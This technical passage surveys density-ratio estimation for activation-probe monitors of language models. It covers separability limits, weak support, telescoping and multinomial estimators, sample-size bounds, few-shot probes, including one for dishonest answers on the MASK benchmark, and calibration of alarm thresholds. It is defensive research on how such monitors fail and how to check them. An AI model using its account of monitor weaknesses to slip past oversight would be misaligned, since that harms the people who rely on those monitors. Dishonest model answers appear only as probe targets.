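Even two samples from the same distribution can look perfectly separated. A 1965 result by Thomas Cover implies that if we label n points in d dimensions at random, some hyperplane will usually separate the labels when n is below about 2d. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, this can happen with up to roughly 8,200 examples.

Logistic regression has no finite solution on separable data. Doubling the weights of a probe that separates the classes makes every correct answer more confident, which always lowers the loss. The estimated log ratios therefore diverge unless the weights are penalized or training stops early, in which case their scale depends more on the penalty or the stopping time than on the data.

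Cover's count assumes balanced, random labels. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives the boundary for other cases, assuming normally distributed features. When 90% of the labels fall in one class, a finite solution requires about 3.9 examples per coordinate, or about 16,000 for 4,096 coordinates. The 1,000 harmful and 9,000 benign requests in the earlier example would be too few, even if the labels were unrelated to the activations. If the labels do depend on the activations, more examples are needed, and the number grows without limit as the dependence strengthens.

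Existing probes can fall on either side of this boundary. The high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues takes 8,192 numbers as input and was trained on about 8,000 messages, so a plain linear probe with one activation per message could have fitted random labels. The cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues, by contrast, had about 200 training chunks for each of its 5,120 coordinates.

Activations may effectively have far fewer dimensions than coordinates, which would make ratios easier to estimate. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to data made up of low-dimensional pieces, where the limit becomes twice the number of dimensions that the smallest piece spans. If activations filled a flat 20-dimensional subspace, random labels would stop being separable at about 40 examples. However, a curved 20-dimensional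 surface can span many more than 20 dimensions. A little noise in the remaining directions also restores the original limit, because a probe with no penalty on its weights can use very large ones to magnify tiny differences.

### Three levels of weak support

The support of a distribution is the region where it puts probability. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mismatches between two supports into three levels. The survey covers whole sequences, where the ratios at each step multiply and any weakness grows with length, but the levels apply equally to single activations.

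| Level | Condition | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage | The target reaches places where the reference has zero probability | It has no finite value there, and data can at best give bounds on results that depend on it |
| Thin overlap | The reference covers the target, but the ratio has no upper limit | It exists and samples can estimate it, but slowly and with high or even infinite variance |
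| Singular distributions | The two distributions lie on different sets, such as separate thin surfaces | No density ratio exists, and an estimator has to smooth the data or estimate something else |

Chen and colleagues classify the density chasm as a case of thin overlap. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the two distributions share only 0.14% of their probability. The ratio always averages 1 over benign activations, but in this example its square averages about 6 × 10¹⁷.

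They also warn against confusing thin overlap with missing coverage. Capping very large ratios reduces the variance when the overlap is thin, but no cap can make the ratio estimable where the reference has no data. The relative ratio gets around missing coverage because its denominator includes part of the target, which Xu and colleagues give as its main appeal. With α = 0.5, it equals 2 wherever the reference is absent, regardless of the extent of the gap in coverage.

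How far apart two sets of activations are depends on which sets are compared. Harmful and benign requests in realistic test sets seem to overlap substantially, at least in the directions that current probes use. If the high-stakes probe's scores were normal with equal spread, its AUROC of 0.916 would correspond to centres about 1.95 standard deviations apart and a KL divergence of 1.9 nats. The full activations could be much further apart, because reducing them to a score can lower the divergence but can't raise it. Harmful and benign training examples could also be further apart, since style alone might separate them if a language model wrote the harmful ones and real users wrote the benign ones.

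Coverage is likely to be lacking whenever traffic includes something that the reference sample missed. For example, the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly all of the Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues used, because the reference set contained none.

Singular distributions are harder to rule out. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a peak intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally, of 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 for models with up to 4,096 coordinates. The local geometry can also depend on the kind of prompt. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used the intrinsic dimension of a prompt's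 token activations at each layer to distinguish malicious from benign prompts. If harmful and benign activations lay on different 20-dimensional surfaces, they would have no density ratio.

A finite sample can't show whether a surface has no thickness or is merely thin. Consider two parallel surfaces one unit apart, each blurred by normal noise. The KL divergence between them is 50 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5,000 nats when it is 0.01. With no noise, the distributions are singular and the ratio is undefined. A classifier would separate the samples perfectly in all three cases, so a developer may not know whether the ratio is enormous or undefined. Either way, a probe's output depends mainly on the probe's form.

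### Telescoping

Telescoping, the remedy that Rhodes and colleagues proposed, replaces one wide gap with several narrow ones. It has three steps:

1. Pair target samples x₀ with reference samples x_m at random and mix them, using √(1 − α²)x₀ + αx_m. Each value of α between 0 and 1 gives an intermediate dataset, called a waymark.
2. Train a classifier, called a bridge, to distinguish each waymark from the next.
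3. Add the log ratios from all the bridges. The intermediate densities cancel, which leaves log p(x) − log q(x).

In the example with 4,096 coordinates, three waymarks with α at 0.66, 0.87 and 0.97 would divide the distance of 6.4 into four steps of 1.6. The best classifier for each step would misclassify 21% of the samples, so the samples would contain plenty of information about where the two densities cross.

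On the one-dimensional problem, four bridges trained on 100 samples estimated the ratio more accurately than one classifier trained on 100,000. On normal distributions with up to 320 dimensions, telescoping accurately estimated average log ratios as high as 80 nats, while a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. Telescoping also improved models of handwritten digits. It adds little computation at runtime if the bridges are linear, because a sum of linear probes is also a linear probe.

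The weakness is that each bridge must score activations unlike those in its training data. The table shows what each of the four bridges must output for a typical harmful activation (z = 6.4).

| Centres of the two training sets | Correct log ratio at z = 6.4 | Distance from the nearer centre |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 and 4.8 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 4.8 and 3.2 | 3.84 | 1.6 |
| 3.2 and 1.6 | 6.40 | 3.2 |
| 1.6 and 0 | 8.96 | 4.8 |
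| Sum | 20.48 | |

The bridge furthest from its training data contributes the most. Extrapolation works here because the true log ratio is a straight line. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch between training and evaluation data but did not find it harmful in their experiments, perhaps because their bridges shared most of their parameters. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) did find it harmful in a one-dimensional test with well-separated distributions. Every bridge was accurate on its own training distribution, but both the individual bridges and their sum were wrong on samples from the original two distributions.

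If activations lie near a thin, curved surface, mixing two of them gives a point off the surface. Real activations and the first waymark would then be easy to tell apart, which recreates the chasm at the first bridge. The digit experiments suggest that the way of mixing matters, since mixing raw pixels gave a clearly worse model than mixing in the coordinates of a fitted density model, although it still beat a single classifier. Rhodes and colleagues also suggest checking whether the loss of any bridge settles close to zero during training, which means that bridge has a chasm of its own. The same check makes sense for an ordinary probe.

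The other problem is a shortage of examples, which telescoping can't fix. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign activations of 4,096 coordinates each, some weight vector almost certainly gives every harmful example a score of 1 and every benign one a score of 0. All the mixtures at a given waymark then have the same score, √(1 − α²), and this score differs between waymarks. A linear probe can therefore separate every neighbouring pair of waymarks perfectly, and generating more mixtures from the same examples doesn't help.

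### The continuous limit

*Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (Choi, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lets the number of waymarks go to infinity. A variable t runs from 0 at one distribution to 1 at the other, and a network learns the rate at which the log density at a point x changes with t. Integrating that rate over t gives the log ratio. Training doesn't require the true rate, because integration by parts turns the squared error into averages that can be estimated from samples.

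In tests on normal distributions with 40, 80, 160 and 320 dimensions, Choi and colleagues' method matched the true average log ratios and was more accurate than telescoping, while a single classifier failed completely above 40 dimensions. Training takes longer as the distributions move apart, and Choi and colleagues did not know which path between them is best. The choice of path can greatly affect accuracy. In one setting of a simulated test in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026), three standard paths gave mean squared errors of 0.40, 2.8 and 7.2, and their ranking changed in other settings.

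The main drawback for a monitor is that computing the integral takes several passes through the network for every activation. Newer versions need fewer passes. When each method was limited to two network evaluations, the method in *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) had a mean squared error of 0.72 on a 40-nat problem, compared with 1,216 for the method of Choi and colleagues. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the whole integral in a single step. Any path made by mixing activations can still leave the surface the activations lie on, as telescoping's waymarks do.

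### Multinomial classification

Srivastava and colleagues avoid the mismatch between training and use by training a single classifier on samples from the target, the reference, and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap both. The classifier predicts which distribution each sample came from. With equal class weights, the log ratio is the classifier's logit for the target minus its logit for the reference. The auxiliary samples fill the gap between the target and the reference, so the classifier has training data wherever any of the distributions has probability mass.

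The table compares average log ratios, in nats, for pairs of normal distributions.

| Dimensions | True value | One classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160 | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
| 320 | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The single classifier's estimates never exceed 30 nats, however large the true value. Kato and Teshima's correction, designed to stop networks from memorising their samples, does even worse on the second 40-dimensional problem, estimating 1.6 nats when the true value is 100.

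The multinomial method is the most accurate in every row except the one with 320 dimensions and a true value of 80, where telescoping comes slightly closer. The multinomial method can overestimate as well as underestimate, and Srivastava and colleagues provide no error bounds. An average also hides errors that cancel between samples. Most of these tests suit the method because its classifier uses quadratic functions and the log ratio of two normal distributions is quadratic. In tests with heavier-tailed distributions, the estimates stayed within about 10% of the true value. Results depend strongly on the auxiliary distributions, which Srivastava and colleagues made in high dimensions by mixing samples linearly. With fewer examples than coordinates, the weight vector that makes telescoping fail would therefore make this method fail too.

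Of these tests, the one closest to a language model's activations is in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026). They reduced text embeddings of encyclopedia articles to 64 dimensions and fitted a generative model to them, so that they could sample from distributions with known densities. The median gaps ranged from 0.8 to 19 nats. They wanted to average a log ratio over a third distribution, which resembles scoring current traffic with a ratio learned from older data. Letting the path between the two distributions pass through samples of the third usually reduced the error. They also prove that the smallest possible margin of error for such an average grows with the gap, even for someone who knows both densities exactly.

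All these methods require samples from both distributions, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) points out, so a developer who has only benign traffic cannot use them.

### Projecting before estimating

Reducing an activation to a few numbers before estimating the ratio deals directly with the shortage of examples. It also changes what the ratio means. Let s be any score computed from the activation x. The density ratio of the score is

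p(s)/q(s) = the average of r(x) over benign activations with score s.

This is a density ratio. A developer who knows only the score can use it in Bayes' rule to get the right probability of harm given that score. But the ratio averages over differences between activations with the same score.

Suppose two independent coordinates each follow N(2,1) for harmful activations and N(0,1) for benign ones, as in the worked example, and the score is the first coordinate alone. An activation at (1, 3) has a score of 1. The ratio at that score is correctly 1, because harmful and benign activations are equally common among those whose first coordinate is 1. Including the second coordinate would add 4 to the log ratio and raise the ratio to about 55.

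How much evidence remains depends on the projection. If 4,096 coordinates each differ by 0.1, their sum keeps all 20.48 nats, whereas 64 of the coordinates keep only 0.32 nats and give an AUROC of 0.71. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance, would find the right direction if fitted to a large enough, balanced mix of harmful and benign activations. If fitted to benign activations alone, it would not single out that direction, because benign activations vary equally in all directions.

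In *High-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation with Extensions to Approximate Likelihood Computation*, Izbicki, Lee and Schafer (2014) object to explicit dimension reduction because of this loss. They instead build the ratio from smooth functions that follow the shape of the reference data, so they need only a few functions when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Their method beat KLIEP and uLSIF on galaxy data, but that data had only 10 dimensions. The method also starts from Gaussian kernels, so it would work on activations only if the distances between activations still reflect the surface they lie near.

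Projecting the data to fewer dimensions doesn't necessarily close the gap between the two distributions. For example, the sum of the coordinates is a single number, but its two distributions are still 6.4 standard deviations apart. An invertible transformation can't close the gap either, because it leaves every density ratio unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues tested a method that first maps both samples through an invertible network, and its estimates stayed between 9 and 15 nats while the true values ranged from 20 to 356. For activations, a plausible order would be to project first, check on held-out examples what the projection loses, and then use telescoping or the multinomial method if the scores are still far apart.

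### When the order is enough

An alarm can work well even when the data are too well separated to estimate the ratio accurately. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, a threshold at z = 3.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 99.95%. Only the order of the scores near that threshold matters, so a wrong scale does no harm if the threshold is set on the same scale. A crude probe whose weights are the difference between the averages of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign examples would do almost as well, with a recall of about 99.7% at the same false-positive rate.

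The direction of the evidence is easier to estimate than its size. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) reports that in 20 dimensions, an interval for the log ratio could miss the true value and still correctly exclude zero. Knowing the direction may be enough for an alarm whose threshold is near a ratio of 1.

Reweighting depends on the actual values of the ratios, and it can fail when the two distributions are far apart, even if every ratio is exactly right. If a developer weights 10,000 benign activations by their true ratios to make them stand in for harmful ones, the weights should average 1, but they would usually average about 0.01 or less. This is because nearly all of the expected total comes from benign activations around z = 6.4, which occur less than once in a billion draws. Adding log ratios across tokens or monitors also depends on their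 values, since a single token or monitor with inflated log ratios can outweigh all the others.

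## How many examples it takes to learn a ratio

Ranking activations correctly also takes far fewer examples than learning the ratio. In thousands of dimensions, no method can learn an arbitrary smooth ratio from any sample a developer could collect. But probes often work well after a few hundred examples, and sometimes after ten.

### The best possible rate

Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, prove how fast the error can shrink as the samples grow. For the best possible method, facing the hardest ratio that their assumptions allow, the typical error at a point falls in proportion to

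n^(−β/(2β + d)).

Statisticians call this the minimax rate, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the smaller of the two samples. The smoothness β is 1 if the ratio changes at most in proportion to distance, and 2 if the same holds for its slope. The rate requires independent examples. Near the point in question, both densities must also stay below a fixed limit, and the reference density must not vanish, which rules out a density chasm.

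The minimax rate comes from a trade-off between two errors. To estimate the ratio at x, a simple method compares the fraction of each sample that lies within a distance h of x. Ignoring constants, about nh^d examples lie there, so the random error is about 1/√(nh^d). The ratio also varies within that distance, which adds an error of about h^β. For β above 1, achieving this error requires fitting a polynomial inside the neighbourhood instead of counting examples. The two errors balance at h = n^(−1/(2β + d)), and substituting this h into either one gives the minimax rate. Estimation is harder in high dimension because a neighbourhood's volume shrinks as h^d, so a small neighbourhood contains almost no examples.

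The table takes β = 2. Its last column sets the unknown constant in front of the rate to 1.

| Dimensions | Growth in sample size that halves the error | Examples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times | 316 |
| 5 | 23 times | 32,000 |
| 10 | 128 times | 10 million |
| 20 | 4,096 times | 10¹² |
| 4,096 | 10⁶¹⁷ times | 10²⁰⁵⁰ |

Alfano and colleagues had 233,735 harmful chunks for training their cyber-misuse probe, an unusually large set. That many examples would reduce the error from 1, its value for a single example, to 0.17 in 10 dimensions, but only to 0.994 in 4,096 dimensions. Extra smoothness helps only when β is extremely large, since even a rate of n^(−1/4) would require β = 2,048.

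These figures show only the rough scale of the problem, because the rate describes what happens as n grows while d stays fixed, and the constant can depend on d. *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (2024) points out, for a related problem, that proving the number of examples must grow exponentially with d requires a sharper bound, which exists for density estimation.

The same theory supports estimating the ratio directly. Holzmann and Meister assume that the ratio is smooth, without assuming that the densities are, and show that under these assumptions no method can reliably estimate either density, however large the samples. Activations may well cluster by language or topic, which would make both densities jagged. If the clusters appear in harmful and benign traffic alike, they cancel in the ratio.

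### When more benign examples help

Because the size of the smaller sample determines how quickly the estimate converges, a developer can't keep making up for a shortage of harmful examples by adding benign ones. But extra benign examples can help a lot at first, particularly at the high ratios that trigger alarms.

In the worked example, if we draw 1,000 harmful activations from N(2,1) and 1,000 benign ones from N(0,1), about 48 harmful examples but only 0.9 benign ones land between 2.9 and 3.1, so the benign count causes most of the error in the estimated ratio. With 100,000 benign examples, about 89 land there, and the ratio's relative error is roughly the square root of 1/48 + 1/89, or 18%. Adding more benign examples cannot reduce it below 14%, the error from the 48 harmful ones.

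### What escapes the bound

The minimax rate applies when nothing is known about the ratio except its smoothness. Activations may have more structure than that.

They may, for instance, lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than coordinates. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) proves that for regression, the surface's intrinsic dimension replaces d in the rate, at least for smoothness up to 1. *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for estimating a single distribution. If this carries over to ratios, the relevant rows of the table are those for 5 to 38 dimensions, the range of published estimates for language models. These dimensions are far below 4,096, but only the bottom of the range is practical. At 20 dimensions, halving the error still takes thousands of times more data.

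A parametric form helps much more. If the log ratio is linear in the activation, 4,097 numbers specify it, and the error falls as n^(−1/2) in any fixed number of dimensions. Halving the error then takes four times as many examples instead of 10⁶¹⁷ times. The number of examples the developer needs to begin with still grows with the number of coordinates, but roughly in proportion rather than exponentially. If the true log ratio isn't linear, though, a linear probe converges to the best linear approximation, and more data won't fix the remaining error.

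Regularisation lowers the requirement further by assuming in advance which directions matter. Suppose activations vary with variance 100 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the other 4,076. In linear regression with a penalty of 1 on the squared weights, a direction with variance v counts as v/(v + 1) of a free parameter, so the total is about 60 parameters instead of 4,096. But if the evidence of harm lies in one of the low-variance directions, the penalty shrinks that direction's weight to about 1% of the correct value, and the probe misses the evidence.

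### Recent theory for neural networks

Earlier theory mostly assumed that the ratio has an upper limit. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, drop this assumption for neural networks trained with the least-squares or logistic loss. Their networks reach the minimax rate, apart from factors of log n, if the ratio grows no faster than a polynomial and the probability of a ratio above t, under the reference distribution, falls at least exponentially in t. For the logistic loss, ratios very close to zero must also be rare.

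Even two normal distributions with different means violate the theorem's condition. In the worked example, about one benign activation in 2,000 has a ratio above 100, whereas an exponential distribution with mean 1 exceeds 100 with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The theorem also caps the network's output at no more than (log n)², where n is the number of examples from each distribution. With 1,000 examples from each, the cap is at most 48, which is below the threshold ratio of 65 that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% in the worked example.

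Waida and Kanamori (2026), in *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?*, study a ratio that needs no labels. Self-supervised learning often makes two altered versions of each data item, such as two crops of one photograph, and trains a network to recognise that they belong together. The spectral variant does this by estimating

p(x, x′) / [p(x)p(x′)],

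which says how much more often x and x′ occur as a pair than they would if drawn independently. Its loss is the least-squares loss behind uLSIF.

Versions of this method provably reach the minimax rate, up to log factors. A pair of items with 10 numbers each has 20 dimensions, so when β = 2, with β defined as in the table, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. The rate improves if the ratio is a sum of a limited number of products, each multiplying a function of x by the same function of x′. The method then only has to learn functions of one item, so halving the error takes 128 times as much data, as it would in 10 dimensions.

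Neither paper establishes that activations meet its assumptions. The number of coordinates remains in the exponent of both rates, and nobody has measured how smooth the ratio is for a language model's activations. Waida and Kanamori also require the density to stay above a positive minimum everywhere in a cube, a condition that fails if activations lie near a thin surface. Their ratio compares pairs with unrelated items, rather than harmful activations with benign ones.

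Both papers also bound an average error, which can be small even when errors on rare inputs are large. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for regression with ReLU networks, which build functions from flat pieces. With n examples in d dimensions, such a network can have the best possible average error while its largest error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d + 1)). In 10 dimensions, halving the largest error then takes at least 2,048 times as much data. Networks with smooth activation functions can do better if the target function is built up from functions of a few variables each. For linear models, the largest error is at most a fixed multiple of the average error. This is a point in favour of linear probes, since alarms depend on rare activations.

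### Probes trained on a handful of harmful examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes work when harmful examples are extremely scarce. One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The other was to detect dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. For this second task, they kept only cases where the model appeared to know the truth, so that a probe would not simply detect ignorance.

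Each probe's training set contained a few positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall, percentage points |
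|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, but the advantage did not reliably carry over from emails to text messages. The loss for the linear probes gave both classes equal total weight, so the probes' scores need no correction for class odds even though the training set was imbalanced.

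In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, probes on larger models tended to do better with the same few positive examples. The trend was uneven, and on text messages probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat those on the 4-billion one.

A real monitor may perform worse than these results suggest. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that spam is a simple concept for a language model. They also report the five best of 13 probe designs, and a developer with three harmful examples has none to spare to test which designs work best.

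### Learning curves with more data

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes predicted the model's later behavior, including the answer it would reach after reasoning, whether it would refuse, and whether it would follow a required format. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough for high accuracy. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that a probe for judging whether an answer is correct did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000.

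Ashok and May also found that probes on a 70-billion-parameter model consistently outperformed those on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. More data can't supply information that the activations lack. Their probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, and they were less accurate when the output was long.

A plateau in accuracy is weak evidence that rare errors have stopped falling. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove nine out of ten false alarms but change accuracy on a balanced test set by less than half a percentage point. Behaviour such as refusing is also easy to label automatically and common enough to supply thousands of examples, unlike the misbehaviour that a tripwire is meant to catch.

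### Why ten examples can rank well

The theory and the experiments are consistent because they concern different tasks. The minimax rate describes the worst-case error in estimating the whole ratio function, whereas training a probe only requires finding one direction along which harmful activations tend to score higher.

The earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates shows the difference. Harmful activations average 0.1 higher in every coordinate, and the probe's weights are the difference between the two sample means. The table gives the probe's typical performance on new activations, with recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

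| Harmful examples | AUROC, equal number of benign | AUROC, 10,000 benign | Recall, equal number of benign | Recall, 10,000 benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 18% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 91% | 99% |

With only ten harmful examples, the weights are mostly noise, but the noise across thousands of coordinates largely averages out in the score, while the small shifts add up. Extra benign examples also improve AUROC less as the number of harmful examples grows, as Tyagi and Heimersheim found.

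The ratio from the same probe is useless. If the developer has ten harmful and 10,000 benign examples and puts the two sample means into the formula for normal distributions with variance 1, the estimated log ratio averages about −184 on new harmful activations and −225 on new benign ones. The correct averages are +20 and −20. The harmful mean estimated from ten examples is so inaccurate that new harmful activations are closer to the estimated benign mean. Harmful activations still tend to score higher than benign ones, so a threshold set on held-out benign scores would work, but a threshold at a ratio of 1 would catch almost no harmful activations.

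The example is an easy case because all harmful activations shift in the same direction. Real harm comes in many kinds, and a small sample can miss some of them. A kind that makes up 10% of harmful requests has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten random examples.

### Duplicates and tokens from one conversation

All these calculations count independent examples, which can be far fewer than the rows in a training file. Ten rewordings of one jailbreak mostly repeat the same information about how jailbreaks differ from ordinary requests. They also repeat that jailbreak's subject and style, so the trained probe may weight those features as if they indicated harm.

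Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write extra spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised recall by about 10 percentage points for the five best probes, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number to 10 or 20 times the original made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar, even though the procedure rejected exact duplicates.

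Tokens from one conversation share a subject, a user and a writing style, and each activation contains information from earlier tokens. Suppose a developer has 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and some feature of the activations has a correlation of 0.1 between any two tokens of the same conversation. For estimating the feature's mean, the 100,000 tokens are worth

100,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 990

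independent ones. Longer conversations would never raise this above 1,000, but 100 more conversations would double it. The cyber-misuse training set has about 200 chunks for each coordinate of the activation, but only about 10 conversations.

Dependence can also make a probe look better than it is. If tokens from one conversation are in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising the conversation. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, discloses that in one of its probe experiments, positions from the same 2,048-token block could fall on both sides of the split. A developer can avoid this by keeping each conversation, and all rewordings of the same prompt, on one side. *Inside-Out* went further and filtered the training questions so that no fact overlapped with the test set.

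## Turning a ratio into an alarm: calibration and thresholds

The score from a monitor based on a density ratio has to be accurate if a developer uses it in a calculation, such as estimating the probability that a request is harmful. If the score only triggers an alarm, the threshold has to give the promised false-positive rate.

A badly wrong estimate of the ratio can still give the right threshold. Suppose a probe triples the true log ratio of the worked example, 2x − 2, and outputs 6x − 6. At x = 2.33 the true ratio is 14, but the probe's output implies a ratio of about 2,900. A developer who sets the threshold at the score that 1% of benign cases exceed still gets a cutoff of x = 2.33, with the same 1% false-positive rate and 37% recall as with the true ratio. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) explains that any statistic, whether or not it is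 a likelihood ratio, gives a valid test once simulations under the hypothesis show which values to expect.

If the ratio is correct, a threshold on it gives a cruder guarantee that needs no benign sample. Wherever the ratio exceeds 100, the target density is more than 100 times the reference density. The target probability of that region is at most 1, so its reference probability must be below 1%. A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the false-positive rate below 1% for any pair of distributions. In the worked example the actual rate is only 0.05%, but recall drops to 10%. The guarantee also fails if the ratio is wrong. At the same threshold, the probe that triples the log ratio flags everything above x = 1.77, which includes 3.9% of benign cases.

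### Checking the ratio

The simplest check is to average the estimated ratio over held-out reference data. For the true ratio,

E_q[r(x)] = ∫ [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ p(x) dx = 1.

*Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing-Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) calls this the Turing identity and describes how to use it to validate numerical calculations. The average depends heavily on rare, large values. In the worked example, the true ratio has a standard deviation of 7.3 over benign activations, so an average over 1,000 of them has a standard error of 0.23. When the distributions are far apart, as in the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, even a correct ratio would usually fail the check.

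The same paper recommends a steadier version, which compares the average of √r over the reference with the average of 1/√r over the target. When r is correct, both equal ∫√(p(x)q(x)) dx, and their variance stays bounded however far apart the distributions are. However, this check can miss exaggerated ratios. The probe that triples the log ratio passes, because both averages are 4.48. That probe would clearly fail the first check, since its average ratio over 1,000 benign cases would usually be above 100.

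A more thorough check treats the score itself as the observation. Let f₁ and f₀ be the densities of the reported log ratio l on target and reference data. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, define a set of log ratios as calibrated if

log [f₁(l) / f₀(l)] = l

at every score. This property is called idempotence: taking the log ratio of the log ratio returns the log ratio. Rearranging gives f₁(l) = eˡf₀(l), and integrating both sides gives the Turing identity, so any score that passes this check also has a mean ratio of 1 on reference data.

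If calibrated log ratios are normally distributed on target data with mean μ, they must be normal on reference data with mean −μ, and both variances must be 2μ. In the worked example the means are 2 and −2 and both variances are 4, as required. The exaggerating probe has means of 6 and −6, so its variances should be 12, but they are 36.

When the scores aren't normal, the developer has to compare the two distributions bin by bin, and the bins that matter most for alarms are nearly empty. In the worked example, 2.4% of harmful cases and 0.044% of benign ones have log ratios between 3.9 and 4.1 (a ratio of about 55), so a sample of 10,000 benign cases would include about four in that range.

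A probe can pass these checks and still ignore useful evidence, as the earlier score did by using only the first of two informative coordinates. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe, 2015) uses a test that would expose the omission. The test weights one sample by the estimated ratio and trains a classifier to tell it from the other sample. If the ratio is exact, the classifier can do no better than chance. In that example, the weighted benign cases would still average 0 on the second coordinate while the harmful ones average 2, so the classifier would tell them apart. The test becomes unreliable when a few large weights dominate the sample.

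### Repairing the scale

Platt scaling is the standard way to fix a score that ranks well but has the wrong scale. It replaces the log odds s with as + b, choosing a and b to best fit the labels of held-out examples. For the exaggerating probe and a balanced held-out set, the fit would be close to a = 1/3 and b = 0. If the set is unbalanced, the usual correction for class odds then turns the result into a ratio. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that fitting on log odds rather than probabilities lets the fit leave a calibrated score unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0.

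Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function to the held-out labels, merging neighbouring groups whose rates of harm are out of order. For example, if four equally large groups, sorted by score, contain 10%, 40%, 20% and 90% harmful cases, the middle two become one group at 30%.

This flexibility has a drawback for a monitor, because it can no longer distinguish scores that have been merged. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared both methods on the confidence that language models express in words. Over 22 combinations of model and task, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold, while Platt scaling kept every level. Isotonic regression also gives the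 highest-scoring held-out cases a probability of 1 if they all happen to be harmful, which implies an infinite ratio.

Platt scaling with a positive *a* preserves the order of the scores, so it produces the same alarms at a given false-positive rate, but it makes the scores usable in Bayes' rule. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of calibration works even when the classifier's ratio is a poor approximation of the true one. The calibrated value is then the correct ratio for the score, averaged over all the activations that share that score.

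### Calibration of medical probes

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured calibration on real activations. They trained linear probes on four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. The questions came in four writing styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical notes and internet slang. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on textbook prose, the style used for training.

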